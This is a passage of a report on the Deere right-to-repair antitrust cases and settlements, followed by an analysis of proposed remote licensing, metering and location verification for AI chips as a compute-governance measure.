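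Thieves could use a tool that resets an immobiliser. Colorado therefore lets the manufacturer verify the person before releasing the reset code, and the CNH memorandum also allows resets during repairs. But an identity check works best online, and Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026) finds that new bills increasingly require repair tools to work offline. Offline tools would help farmers who have no signal in the field, but they would also help thieves. One compromise would be to require a connection only for security resets and let the rest of the tool work offline.

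Popular Science's *John Deere opens up right to repair with a major caveat* reports that companies such as Deere have pointed to the 2021 ransomware attack on the meat company JBS when raising cybersecurity concerns. It is a weak example, because the attackers hit a meat processor's computer systems and did not need a tractor repair tool. The flaws that Sick Codes reported were in Deere's own online systems, and keeping repair software from farmers would not have fixed them. Selling the tool widely gives attackers more copies to study. But cracked copies of the dealers' version had been circulating since at least 2017, so the restriction mainly kept the tool from people who obeyed the law.

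Legislators have taken trade secrets more seriously, and many state repair laws protect them in some form. Colorado separates the tool from the knowledge of how the manufacturer made it. A mechanic can install firmware without seeing its source code, so Deere can supply the file and keep the source code secret. Maryland's wheelchair law, however, makes a manufacturer disclose even a trade secret if a repair depends on it. The dealers' complaint about what they spent on training is a commercial one, and they can still charge for that skill.

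Most of these responses work because a manufacturer can share a repair tool and still control what the firmware does. The same compromise would let the owner of an AI chip replace a faulty part, but it could not extend to issuing licences, because a licence would not restrict anyone who could issue their own.

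## The antitrust cases against Deere and the 2026 settlements

While repair bills were failing in most states, farmers and then the federal government sued Deere under existing antitrust laws. The main one, section 2 of the Sherman Act, forbids a company to monopolise a market. A plaintiff must show both that the company has a monopoly and that it won or kept it by shutting out competitors, rather than simply by offering something better.

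### A monopoly over repairs to machines already sold

The lawsuits were about the market for repairs to Deere machines, and the FTC focused on repairs that need Deere's full software tool. Lawyers call this an aftermarket because customers enter it only once they own the machine. Deere has no monopoly over tractors themselves, since farmers can also buy them from CNH, AGCO or Kubota.

Competition between tractor makers may not keep repair prices down, because it depends on farmers predicting what Deere's repairs will cost and counting that as part of the price when they choose a make. In 1992 the Supreme Court allowed a similar case to go ahead against Kodak, over repairs to its photocopiers, reasoning that buyers may be unable to work out what a machine will cost over its whole life. By the time they find out, they own it, and paying a high repair bill is usually cheaper than replacing the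 machine.

*John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that Deere also argued that it could not monopolise services it did not provide, since its dealers are separate businesses. Judge Iain Johnston, who has both cases in northern Illinois, rejected this argument in June 2025. According to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*, he held that the test is whether a company can control prices or exclude competitors. Deere decided who could use the full repair tool, and it profited from the parts that dealers sold. The same reasoning could apply to a chipmaker that decided who could service licensed AI chips, but it would be much harder to use against a government agency that issued the licences.

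### The rulings that let both cases proceed

Farmers filed a series of suits against Deere in 2022, and the courts combined them. That December, Deere asked Johnston for judgment on the pleadings, which required him to decide whether the farmers could win if their factual claims were true. The Justice Department's antitrust division filed a statement opposing Deere's request.

Johnston refused it on 27 November 2023 in an 89-page opinion. Musharbash, Larsen and Showalter summarise his reasons in *Objection to Final Approval of Proposed Settlement* (2026). A federal rule usually limits antitrust damages to people who bought directly from the offender, but Johnston held that it didn't bar farmers who had paid dealers. Courts also disagree about what the Kodak ruling requires. Some courts let customers sue if they didn't know about the restrictions when they bought the machine, while others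 also require proof that the seller changed its policy afterwards. Johnston found that the farmers' allegations could meet either test.

The FTC sued on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump returned to office. Illinois and Minnesota joined it at the start, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin followed in February. Deere promised to defend itself against what it called a "baseless lawsuit", according to Western Ag Network's *Federal Court Rejects Deere's Motion to Dismiss FTC Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*. It again asked for judgment on the pleadings.

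Johnston turned Deere down again on 9 June 2025. He noted that even farmers who knew about the repair restrictions might not have understood their effects over the life of the machine. He also declined to make the government fit its case into an established category such as tying (making customers take one product to get another), because the effect on competition mattered more at that stage.

Seven weeks after that ruling, Deere began letting customers reprogram controllers. It must have started developing the service before the ruling, but two pending antitrust cases gave it a good reason to launch.

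Johnston did not find in either ruling that Deere had broken the law, because he had not yet weighed any evidence. After the settlements, he probably never will. Other manufacturers with similar locks therefore know that such a case can survive its early stages, but not whether the plaintiffs would win at trial.

### What the class settlement pays

Deere announced on 6 April 2026 that it would settle with the farmers, with no finding of wrongdoing. In Western Ag Network's *Deere Reaches Settlement in Repair Antitrust Case* (2026), Denver Caldwell, a Deere vice president, said the company was continuing to develop new equipment and technology and was "equally committed" to giving customers and other service providers access to repair resources.

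Deere agreed to pay $99 million plus interest into a fund. Anyone who paid an authorised dealer to repair large Deere farm equipment between 10 January 2018 and 18 May 2026 can claim a share, according to the University of Maryland. DTN's *Deere Settles Repair Lawsuit for $99M* (2026) reports that the farmers' lawyers used Deere's records to estimate that the group includes "well in excess of 200,000 farmers". Deere also promised ten years of access, on fair and reasonable terms, to the digital tools needed to maintain, diagnose and repair the machines.

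In return, class members give up every claim arising from the events described in their complaint, including state-law claims. They would also lose the right to sue over crops that spoiled while a machine was out of action, although the fund pays nothing for those losses.

The $99 million settlement is well below the $190.0 million to $387.3 million that the farmers' expert, the economist Russell Lamb, estimated they had overpaid because of Deere's restrictions. If the farmers had won at trial, antitrust law would have tripled their damages. Their lawyers may take up to $45 million of the settlement in fees and $6 million in costs, which would leave the farmers about $48 million. With smaller deductions, the farmers might share about $79 million.

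| Money for farmers | Share of overcharge, low to high estimate | Share of tripled damages, low to high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fund, $99 million | 52% to 26% | 17% to 9% |
| After smaller deductions, $79 million | 42% to 20% | 14% to 7% |
| After the largest expected fees and costs, $48 million | 25% to 12% | 8% to 4% |

The class lawyers put the recovery at 26% to 53% of the overcharge, using the comparison most favorable to the settlement. The usual range is 5% to 15%, according to an article in The Drive that Tsai (2026) quotes in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*. Musharbash and colleagues, who represent a farmer opposed to the settlement, used the comparison least favorable to it.

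The farmers would have received tripled damages only if they had won. Leaving aside costs, delay and the value of the tools, a guaranteed $99 million is worth as much as a 17% chance of winning $570 million, or a 9% chance of winning $1.16 billion. The farmers' chances were probably better than that after Johnston's rulings, but they still had to prove Lamb's figures against Deere's experts and then defend any victory on appeal. Their lawyers told the court that the regional appeals court had set no standard for part of this kind of claim, and that losing would have meant years of litigation "with no relief for farmers".

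The value of the tools is harder to judge. News From The States reports that the settlement's website values them at between $293.9 million and $648 million, but according to Musharbash and colleagues, the class lawyers' filings do not explain how they reached their estimate. The lawyers have a financial interest in the estimate because they plan to ask for up to a third of the settlement's total value, capped at $45 million. A third of the cash alone would be $33 million, so counting the tools could earn them another $12 million.

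### Wilson Farms' objection

The farmer opposed to the deal is Jared Wilson, who grows corn and soybeans on about 3,100 acres in Missouri and was one of the original plaintiffs. In November 2022 his Deere combine broke down during harvest. The dealer's technician first blamed a sensor and then a controller, but the fault was in a valve that the dealership had in stock. Wilson couldn't fit the valve himself because he couldn't reprogram the controller to accept it. During the four days he waited, his soybean pods burst open in the dry weather, and he lost nearly $30,000 worth of crops.

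In October 2025 the class lawyers asked Wilson for comments on the terms they planned to propose to Deere. He told them the terms would do little for farmers. The lawyers then used a footnote in their request for approval to remove his farm as a class representative, and two days later told him they no longer represented him. He filed his objection through new lawyers on 29 June 2026.

They calculate that if 200,000 farmers claimed, the average payment would be between $240 and $395, which might not cover one visit from a dealer. Far fewer may claim, in which case each would probably receive more. Claiming could be awkward because the fund pays by the hours of labour spent on each repair, and the dealers' invoices that Wilson checked gave only the total labour charge.

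The lawyers also argue that the court should treat the deal as a nuisance settlement, meaning one that costs the defendant less than fighting the case. They point out that Apple reported spending about $83 million to fight a suit by the games company Epic. But they compare this with the $48 million to $78 million that farmers might receive, not the full $99 million that Deere would pay. Their argument about deterrence is stronger, because the payment is about 2% of Deere's net income for its 2025 financial year and is unlikely to change the company's behaviour by itself.

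Much of the objection concerns the promised tools. The original settlement did not forbid retaliation against farmers who used them, appoint anyone to monitor Deere or keep Johnston in charge of enforcement. A farmer with a complaint would have had to bring a new case and argue over what "fair and reasonable" meant. Deere's promise lasts ten years, but a well-kept tractor can last 20 to 30. In June 2026, Deere's kit for connecting a computer to a machine cost $1,100 on top of the annual licence for PRO Service, and it was out of stock.

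Johnston gave the settlement preliminary approval on 18 May 2026, finding "no obvious reasons to doubt its fairness", as DTN's *Deere Planned Settlement Clears Hurdle* (2026) reports. He approved an amended version on 17 August. He also refused Wilson's request to file further arguments about the amendment, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Deere's lawyers had complained that Wilson was trying to become "a roving appendage to the litigation". Wilson's lawyers had hinted at self-dealing by the class lawyers, but Johnston noted that they had offered no evidence.

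The court has not yet ruled on the objection. Johnston set deadlines of 4 December 2026 for other objections and 31 December for claims. He will decide on final approval after a fairness hearing, which he moved from October to 19 January 2027.

### What the FTC order requires

Four days after Deere announced the class settlement, Johnston asked in court whether there was still any point in the FTC's case (Koenig, 2026, *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal*). In May he paused the case so that the two sides could negotiate (Koenig, 2026, *FTC And Deere In 'Advanced' Right-To-Repair Settlement Talks*). On 8 July they filed an agreed order that addresses several of the complaints Wilson's lawyers had made nine days earlier.

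The order's central rule is that Deere must offer owners and independent repairers repair resources "equivalent to those Deere then makes available to Deere Dealers". The FTC's text lists 27 functions, including replacing an engine, calibrating a machine and reprogramming a controller. It also covers anything else a machine needs to work fully to factory specifications. The class settlement originally covered only tools without which a machine could not work as designed, and Wilson's lawyers feared that Deere would interpret this narrowly.

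Several of the 27 functions deal directly with locks. Owners and independent repairers must be able to disable or reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" that gets in the way of a repair. They must also be able to restore an engine to full operation after an emissions shutdown, and the order gives Deere no extra time to supply this override.

The order does not require Deere to act against any law, regulation or government guidance. Deere's old reason for withholding the override from farmers was EPA guidance, so if the EPA returned to its earlier position, Deere might be able to withhold the override again.

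Offline reprogramming, which Deere must add by the end of 2026, could also make a repair less dependent on its servers working that day.

The order sets no price. Deere must charge "fair and reasonable" terms, which depend on seven factors:

- what dealers pay for similar items, after discounts
- what it costs Deere to prepare, maintain and distribute the item
- what other manufacturers charge
- what owners and independent repairers can afford
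- how Deere distributes the item
- how much people use it
- inflation

The class settlement lists the same factors except affordability. The FTC doesn't weight the factors, and they can conflict. For example, a small farm might be unable to afford a tool at a price that covers Deere's costs. Wilson's lawyers also object to using competitors' prices as a guide, since the competitors may restrict repairs too. Freshfields' *FTC’s John Deere Settlement Signals Scrutiny of Aftermarket Repair Restrictions* (2026) points out that such a flexible standard leaves the FTC free to judge each complaint about prices. Farmers will therefore depend on how much interest future commissioners take in such complaints.

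Deere can give dealers a head start on new tools, but it must share a tool once more than half of its US dealer locations have it. The FTC's chairman explains in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026) that by then a tool is past the experimental stage and likely to affect competition. Wilson's lawyers had attacked the same threshold in the class settlement, arguing that Deere could keep each new tool just below it and that a tool for a regional crop might never reach it.

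The reporting rules have the same weakness, because Deere has to describe a new tool in its regular reports only after the tool passes the same halfway mark. But the FTC can ask for more information at any time. It could also argue that if a new model cannot be fully repaired without a tool, that tool falls under the main rule of equal access, which has no threshold. The order directs the court to interpret it in a way that restores competition, which would help that argument.

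Deere must also instruct its dealers to promote the tools and not to retaliate against anyone who uses them, for instance by refusing finance or parts. The dealers are not parties to the case, so this is weaker than a direct ban. But in the letter it must send them, Deere cites their dealer agreements and tells them to promote the tools "actively and aggressively". Dealers can still consider a customer's location, creditworthiness and compliance with the law.

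### How the FTC can enforce it

Deere must report to the FTC and the five states every 60 days until it has supplied all the tools, and then once a year. It must list complaints about access and retaliation and explain how it set its prices. The FTC will not accept a bare statement that Deere has complied. Officials can inspect company records on five days' notice.

If Deere violates the order, the FTC or a state can ask the court to hold it in contempt. Courts usually require clear and convincing evidence, but Deere has agreed that the government need only show that a violation is more likely than not. The order lasts ten years from the day the judge signs it, and the court can extend it if Deere violates it. After the order expires, the government has four years to bring a case over earlier violations.

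Deere's 2023 agreement with the Farm Bureau included none of this and had no penalties. Willie Cade, who had told legislators about earlier broken promises, said the order "gives farmers real hope", according to 404 Media. Nathan Proctor, who runs U.S. PIRG's repair campaign, called the order "much better" than the class settlement.

The farmers' lawyers and Deere have since amended the class settlement so that it and the FTC settlement cover the same repair resources and have the same meaning. The amendment addresses some of Wilson's complaints about the tools. It doesn't clearly extend the FTC order's rules on reporting and retaliation to the class settlement, and only the FTC and the states can enforce that order.

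Advocates were less happy with how the case ended. *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reports questions about why the Trump administration did not go to trial. A trial could have produced a ruling that Deere broke the law, which would have put pressure on other manufacturers. Instead, Deere neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay the states $1 million for their legal costs (*Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions*, Insurance Journal, 2026).

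Ferguson makes the opposite complaint. As a commissioner, he voted against filing the suit because Deere and the FTC were already negotiating. He accuses the commission's former Democratic majority of wanting "one more press release on their way out the door" and says that farmers could have had relief sooner. They might have, but a company facing a lawsuit has more reason to accept strict terms, and Deere opened up reprogramming only after the FTC sued. Ferguson's case for settling in 2026 is more convincing, because a trial and appeals would have delayed the remaining tools and the FTC might have lost.

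### What Deere keeps

The order gives customers access to Deere's tools, but Deere keeps its rights in the software. It can license the tools without selling them, and it doesn't have to publish source code or accept firmware it has not issued. The first of the 27 functions checks the user's identity and whether that user may see a particular machine's details. A farmer who replaces a controller will still use Deere's program to load Deere's file.

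Deere also does not have to help anyone build a competing tool. Wilson's lawyers wanted Deere to open its programming interfaces so that other companies' software could communicate with the machines. Without this, Deere keeps its monopoly on complete repair tools, though the order regulates it. The order may be enough for a farmer who needs a sensor working by tomorrow, but it will be less useful after it expires, when many of today's tractors will still be in use.

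Dealers also keep some technical advantages. In its complaint, the FTC asked for access to the help desk where Deere's engineers work on unsolved problems. The order instead lets customers search the solutions the engineers have published and call Deere's ordinary customer contact centre. Wilson's lawyers say dealers also have an "Engineering Mode", usable only with Deere's engineers, that offers some of the most powerful ways to repair a tractor's electronics. The order doesn't mention this mode, so farmers may have to rely on the general rule of equal access.

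Deere also keeps the remote link, and the order does not restrict its ability to send commands through it. Customers gain some of the link's benefits, such as wireless software updates and a map of their machines. The lawsuits were about competition in repairs, so remote disablement was never really at issue.

Neither settlement covers Deere's other machines. In May 2026 a landscaping company, Christy Webber & Co., filed a similar class action over repairs to Deere's construction and forestry equipment.

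### Whether the order is in force

Johnston does not appear to have signed the order yet. When the FTC announced the settlement, it noted that such orders have the force of law only once a judge signs them. Its case page still listed the suit as pending in late July. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* also says the deal needs final court approval.

Deere agreed to comply in the meantime, so the fixed dates for supplying tools should still apply. But the ten-year term, the payment to the states, the notices to customers and the compliance reports all run from the day of signature. Until then, outsiders have little information for checking Deere's progress. The 1 August deadline for reprogramming older planters and air seeders has passed, and neither Deere nor the FTC seems to have publicly confirmed that the company met it. The more important deadline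 is 31 December, when offline reprogramming and the rest of the dealers' troubleshooting solutions are due.

One supplier could delay part of the work for longer. An engine manufacturer, which the order calls only "Company A", must approve before Deere can give customers some functions for its controllers. Deere must use its "reasonable best efforts" to get that approval, and then has 90 days to provide the functions. Wilson's lawyers noted that the class settlement had also let suppliers refuse permission but did not require Deere to try to change their minds.

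Few farmers seem to be using PRO Service, which is already available. In September 2026 Boone Ashworth reported in Wired, in a passage that Tsai quotes, that it had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch, which Ashworth called "a relatively small number". The total number of customers must be larger, since farmers don't need to repair their tractors every day. But Ashworth also found that Deere was struggling to make its customers aware of the service. The order requires Deere to write, within 30 days of the judge's signature, to everyone who has bought its farm equipment, parts or repairs in the past three years.

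## How a remote licence for an AI chip would work

Deere still decides which files a tractor's controllers will accept, but after finishing a repair, a farmer needs nothing more from the company until the next repair. The owner of a licensed AI chip would need a new file every few weeks for as long as the chip was in use.

Researchers at two US think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, proposed this kind of lock in January 2024. RAND called it offline licensing because the licence is a signed file and the chip needs no live connection to the issuer. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, then worked out the simplest version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update.

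### From request to expiry

Petrie's design has six steps:

1. The owner reads the identity number of each chip and sends the numbers to a licensing authority, by email if necessary.
2. If the authority approves the owner, it writes a file for each chip. The file contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, which are the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The authority signs the file with its private key.
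3. The owner loads the file onto the chip.
4. The firmware checks that the identity number matches, that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the allowance makes sense. It also checks the signature against the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware.
5. If the licence passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
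6. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it sends an error message and does no more computing until it gets one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under seven days. The chip would also lose the rest of its licence whenever it lost power, so a power cut on the second day would waste most of a week's allowance.

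Software could request and load the licences automatically, and an approved owner might hardly notice them as long as the authority answered on time. Petrie thinks, probably rightly, that most owners would prefer this to giving a regulator remote access to their chips.

Petrie thinks chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because a company might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Chipmakers could still deliver the licences from their existing servers. But the chipmaker would also sign the firmware that contains the authority's public key, so it could replace that key or remove the licence check in its next update. The authority would therefore depend on the chipmaker even if the law gave the authority the final decision on licences.

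### The three hardware features it needs

A chip needs firmware verification, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory for this design to work.

Firmware verification, which secure boot performs, means the chip runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Without it, an owner could write firmware that skips the licence check.

Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling old firmware. A version from before the licensing update would have a genuine signature and no licence check, so the chip would accept it if it verified only the signature. The chip therefore keeps a counter that can only go up, and rejects any firmware whose version number is lower than the counter's value.

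The chip stores its identity number and a record of used licences in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. This memory must also be hard for the owner to change. Otherwise, the owner could copy one identity number onto thousands of chips and use a single licence for all of them, or erase the record and use the same licence for ever.

Petrie suggests keeping the record in eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can blow but not repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with the seven-day licences in Petrie's example, or about eight years with monthly ones. Each restart would also use up a fuse, because the chip would need a new licence.

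A chip without suitable memory could instead produce a random number each time it started and wait for the authority to sign it. An old approval would be useless, because the number would have changed. But after a power cut, a large data centre would need thousands of new signatures before it could do any work.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, lists firmware verification and rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the chip also has secure memory, since it must store the minimum firmware version somewhere, but could not tell how much of that memory was free. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to build and a more robust version would take six.

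Chips already in use are a harder problem, because their owners have no reason to install an update that could switch the chips off. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of keeping the warranty or easy access to future chips. These measures could work on a large cloud company but would have little effect on someone with smuggled chips, who has no warranty to lose.

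### Withholding a licence instead of sending a stop command

An authority could also try to stop a chip by sending it a command, as someone apparently did with the harvesters taken from Melitopol. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that this would be unreliable because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip and can block the command, for example by unplugging a cable. By this reasoning, a licence that needs renewing is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because blocking the authority's messages only makes the licence run out.

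The closest equivalent on a tractor is the emissions shutdown, which also happens without an outside signal. But a farmer can buy exhaust fluid from many suppliers, while only the authority, or someone with its private key, could issue a valid licence.

Under this method, an approved owner's chips also stop if the authority's servers fail or an official loses the owner's application. If the chips instead ran until they received a stop command, a lost command would leave them running, which is much better for honest owners.

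Withholding licences is also slow to take effect. If every chip has a 30-day licence, the "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* could take up to 30 days to work, and longer if owners had saved spare licences. To deal with hoarding, Petrie proposes that the authority issue more licences only after receiving proof, signed by the chip, that the chip has used its earlier ones.

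### What 10,000 chips could do with and without licences

Suppose a chip performs 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100 in the kind of arithmetic used for AI training. The 10^15 in Petrie's licence is a number of clock cycles, and an AI chip does more than half a million operations in each cycle.

There are about 2.6 million seconds in 30 days, so one chip would perform about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in that time, and 10,000 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^25. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The 10,000 chips would pass that threshold in just under 12 days. A real training run would take longer, because chips rarely work at their peak speed for long.

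When the licences lapse in Petrie's version, the chips stop completely. In RAND's version, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it, they fall to 1% of their normal performance, so 10,000 chips with lapsed licences would do the work of 100 normal ones. Those 10,000 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^23 operations in 30 days and need more than three years to reach 10^25.

Leaving the chips at 1% of full speed would let an owner run tests or recover data while waiting for a renewal. For most owners, this limp mode would be nearly as bad as a complete stop, but a very large number of slowed chips could still do significant work. If the licences lapsed on all of the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China, the chips would together do the work of 4,500 at full speed. If that full speed matched an H100's, they could reach 10^25 operations in about 26 days, although the owner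 would have to house and connect all 450,000.

The length of the licence may matter more than the fallback speed. An owner with 30-day licences for 10,000 chips could pass the EU threshold before the authority could refuse a renewal. With seven-day licences, the same chips could perform only about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, before the licences needed renewal. An authority that wants to interrupt dangerous training runs therefore has to issue short licences, which cause more work and more accidental stoppages. Longer licences may be enough to combat smuggling.

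### Licences by time, computation or cluster size

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing scheme into the licence, the meter and the throttling action, which is what the chip does when the licence runs out. Most variants differ in what they meter.

A licence that expires on a calendar date is the easiest for officials to administer, but it needs a clock that keeps running when the chip is off and that the owner can't set back. Petrie avoided the need for such a clock by counting clock cycles, which every AI chip can already do. But a cycle-based licence can sit unused for years without expiring. The chip also uses up licensed cycles while it waits for data, so the owner of a badly run data centre would need more licences for the same work.

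Metering computation suits laws such as the AI Act better, because they set thresholds in operations. A chip could count arithmetic operations, transfers to memory or data sent to other chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, H100s already have counters for several of these, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the firmware. Developers could easily avoid a meter that counts only one kind of arithmetic by doing much of the same work with another kind. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several meters at once, which would also make tampering harder.

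A meter on each chip can't measure the size of a whole training run, because 10,000 chips can each stay within a modest allowance while together training one very large model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a design in which each chip attaches a signed record to every intermediate result it passes on. The records add up to the total computation used to train the model, and the developer can prove that this total is below a limit without revealing the exact figure.

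Limits on cluster size deal with the same problem more crudely. Training the most capable models requires thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, so a rule could leave small groups alone and restrict large ones. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this:

- In a fixed set, a group of chips can exchange data at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside. One proposal would have capped outside traffic at less than a gigabyte a second.
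- With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of every chip it communicates with, and an authority can raise or lower the number allowed.

A fixed set of chips is hard to maintain because chips in large clusters regularly fail, and someone has to authorise each replacement. Data centre operators would probably complain about this, as farmers have about pairing new parts.

Both methods also depend on large training runs needing fast connections, and developers are getting better at training models over slower ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on computers spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are far larger, so this doesn't make the limits useless yet. A time or computation licence would be less affected, because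 each chip would still need its own permission wherever it was.

### Rules that several governments set together

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a much more ambitious design than Petrie's firmware update. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which could inspect everything that went in or out. It could check licences and enforce other rules, such as a requirement for regular safety tests during a large training run. The design would be open source so that rival governments could look for hidden functions.

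Because rules would normally be the same for every owner, a government could not easily use them against one company, whereas a licensing authority could ignore that company's applications. But the guarantee processor might also stop the chip if the owner failed to install an update every three months or so. Owners would then depend on whoever issued the updates about as much as they would on a licensing authority.

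Several governments could share control of either the rules or the licences, and the effect would depend on how many signatures a chip required. If any one member's signature was enough, no single government could shut down another's chips, but a smuggler would need only one friendly government. If every member had to sign, any of them could stop everyone's chips by refusing. Requiring a majority, or two-thirds as Petrie suggests for regulators, would reduce both risks and also protect against the theft of one private key.

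Chips could also have a minimum set of permissions that nobody could revoke, which the proposal compares to a bill of rights. A chip without a licence might still work in a small cluster, or run a particular AI model that authorities had approved as safe. Many businesses that use AI without developing it might then never need a licence. But these permissions would be very hard to correct if they contained a loophole, or if the approved model proved more dangerous than expected.

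David Dalrymple, who first proposed these devices, hoped they could enforce the rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. He and his co-authors now think early versions could not do this. For example, a chip can't detect its user's malicious intentions, and nobody would trust the tamper protection without occasional inspections. Inspectors would need a register of owners and locations, so even the version designed to protect privacy would require owners to give up some of it.

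### How a location check differs from a licence

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is, and the result does not affect how the chip works. The leading method uses trusted servers, often called landmarks, at known locations. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs it with a private key that only it holds, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

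For example, suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore gets its reply in five milliseconds. Light travels about 1,500 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip can be no more than 750 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip could be in China or on a congested network in Malaysia. Replies to several landmarks narrow down the area where the chip could be.

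Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a data centre's walls can block GPS signals and that GPS is easy to fake.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared inspections in person, by mail and by video, as well as inventory software and geolocation. Only in-person inspections and timed replies, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four of its criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

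The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. All the scenarios came from the same model, so their large number is weaker evidence than it seems. But the result is plausible, because a server can check a chip every day for very little money, while an inspector has to travel. CSET still recommends physical inspections when a location check finds something suspicious.

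*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a few dozen landmarks would cost under $1 million over several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the value of the chips.

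Accuracy is a more serious limit. CSET puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method can't reliably tell nearby data centres apart. It also can't show who is using a chip over the internet. A licence can't show that either, unless the authority investigates the owner's customers.

If an owner disconnects a chip from the landmarks, investigators get a lead, but the chip keeps working. A licensed chip could also work offline, which suits data centres that stay disconnected for security, but it would stop when its allowance ran out.

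An authority could combine remote licences with location checks by renewing licences only for chips that pass a check. A chip could also contact the landmarks itself and stop if it couldn't confirm it was in a permitted place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that whoever ran the landmarks could then shut down a particular chip by not answering it. The location check would then work as a very short-term licence.

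### What exists in late 2026

Parts of a licensing system are already in commercial use, but the parts that would make it hard to defeat are not.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Built into Nvidia's H100 |
| Paid licences that unlock processor functions | Intel has sold them |
| Location checks by timed reply | Demonstrated on H100 chips |
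| Software that reports chips' locations | Nvidia's version covers more than 100,000 chips |
| Firmware that counts down a licence | Published design |
| Tamper-resistant meters and off-switches | Published designs, with years of development still needed |
| Cluster limits built into chips | Speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

Intel On Demand is the nearest commercial product to a chip licence. O'Gara and colleagues say customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that RAND saw a similarity between Intel's system and RAND's own proposal. Intel On Demand shows that a chip can check a licence and change what it does accordingly. In the terms used for tractors, though, it is a paid feature lock. A customer who buys no licence gets fewer functions, which is a much milder penalty than losing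 99% of the chip's performance. Intel's customers also have less reason to attack the lock than a smuggler would.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most widely used location software. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 as a free, open-source tool that helps data centres monitor their chips. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

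The tool became less voluntary in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with the tool to become official Nvidia partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require the tool at all "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

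Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Fleet Intelligence relies on chips signing reports about themselves, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so older H100s may be harder to cover. It monitors 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers are estimated to have taken to China in two years. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it can stop a chip, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches.

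Researchers have also built prototypes of some related ideas. One lets an outsider test an AI model without seeing inside it and without showing the developer the test questions. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, found no working prototype of a chip that meters its own computation for a regulator.

Such circuits would take up little of the chip, so space isn't the obstacle. In a later design by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip. Each block checks the licence independently and can disable an essential part of the chip. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

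Time is a bigger problem. The same review cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure licensing hardware, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the hardware would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie's firmware version was supposed to be quicker, ready within about a year of the 2024 paper, but no chipmaker appears to have released one, and manufacturers keep selling chips that work without a licence.

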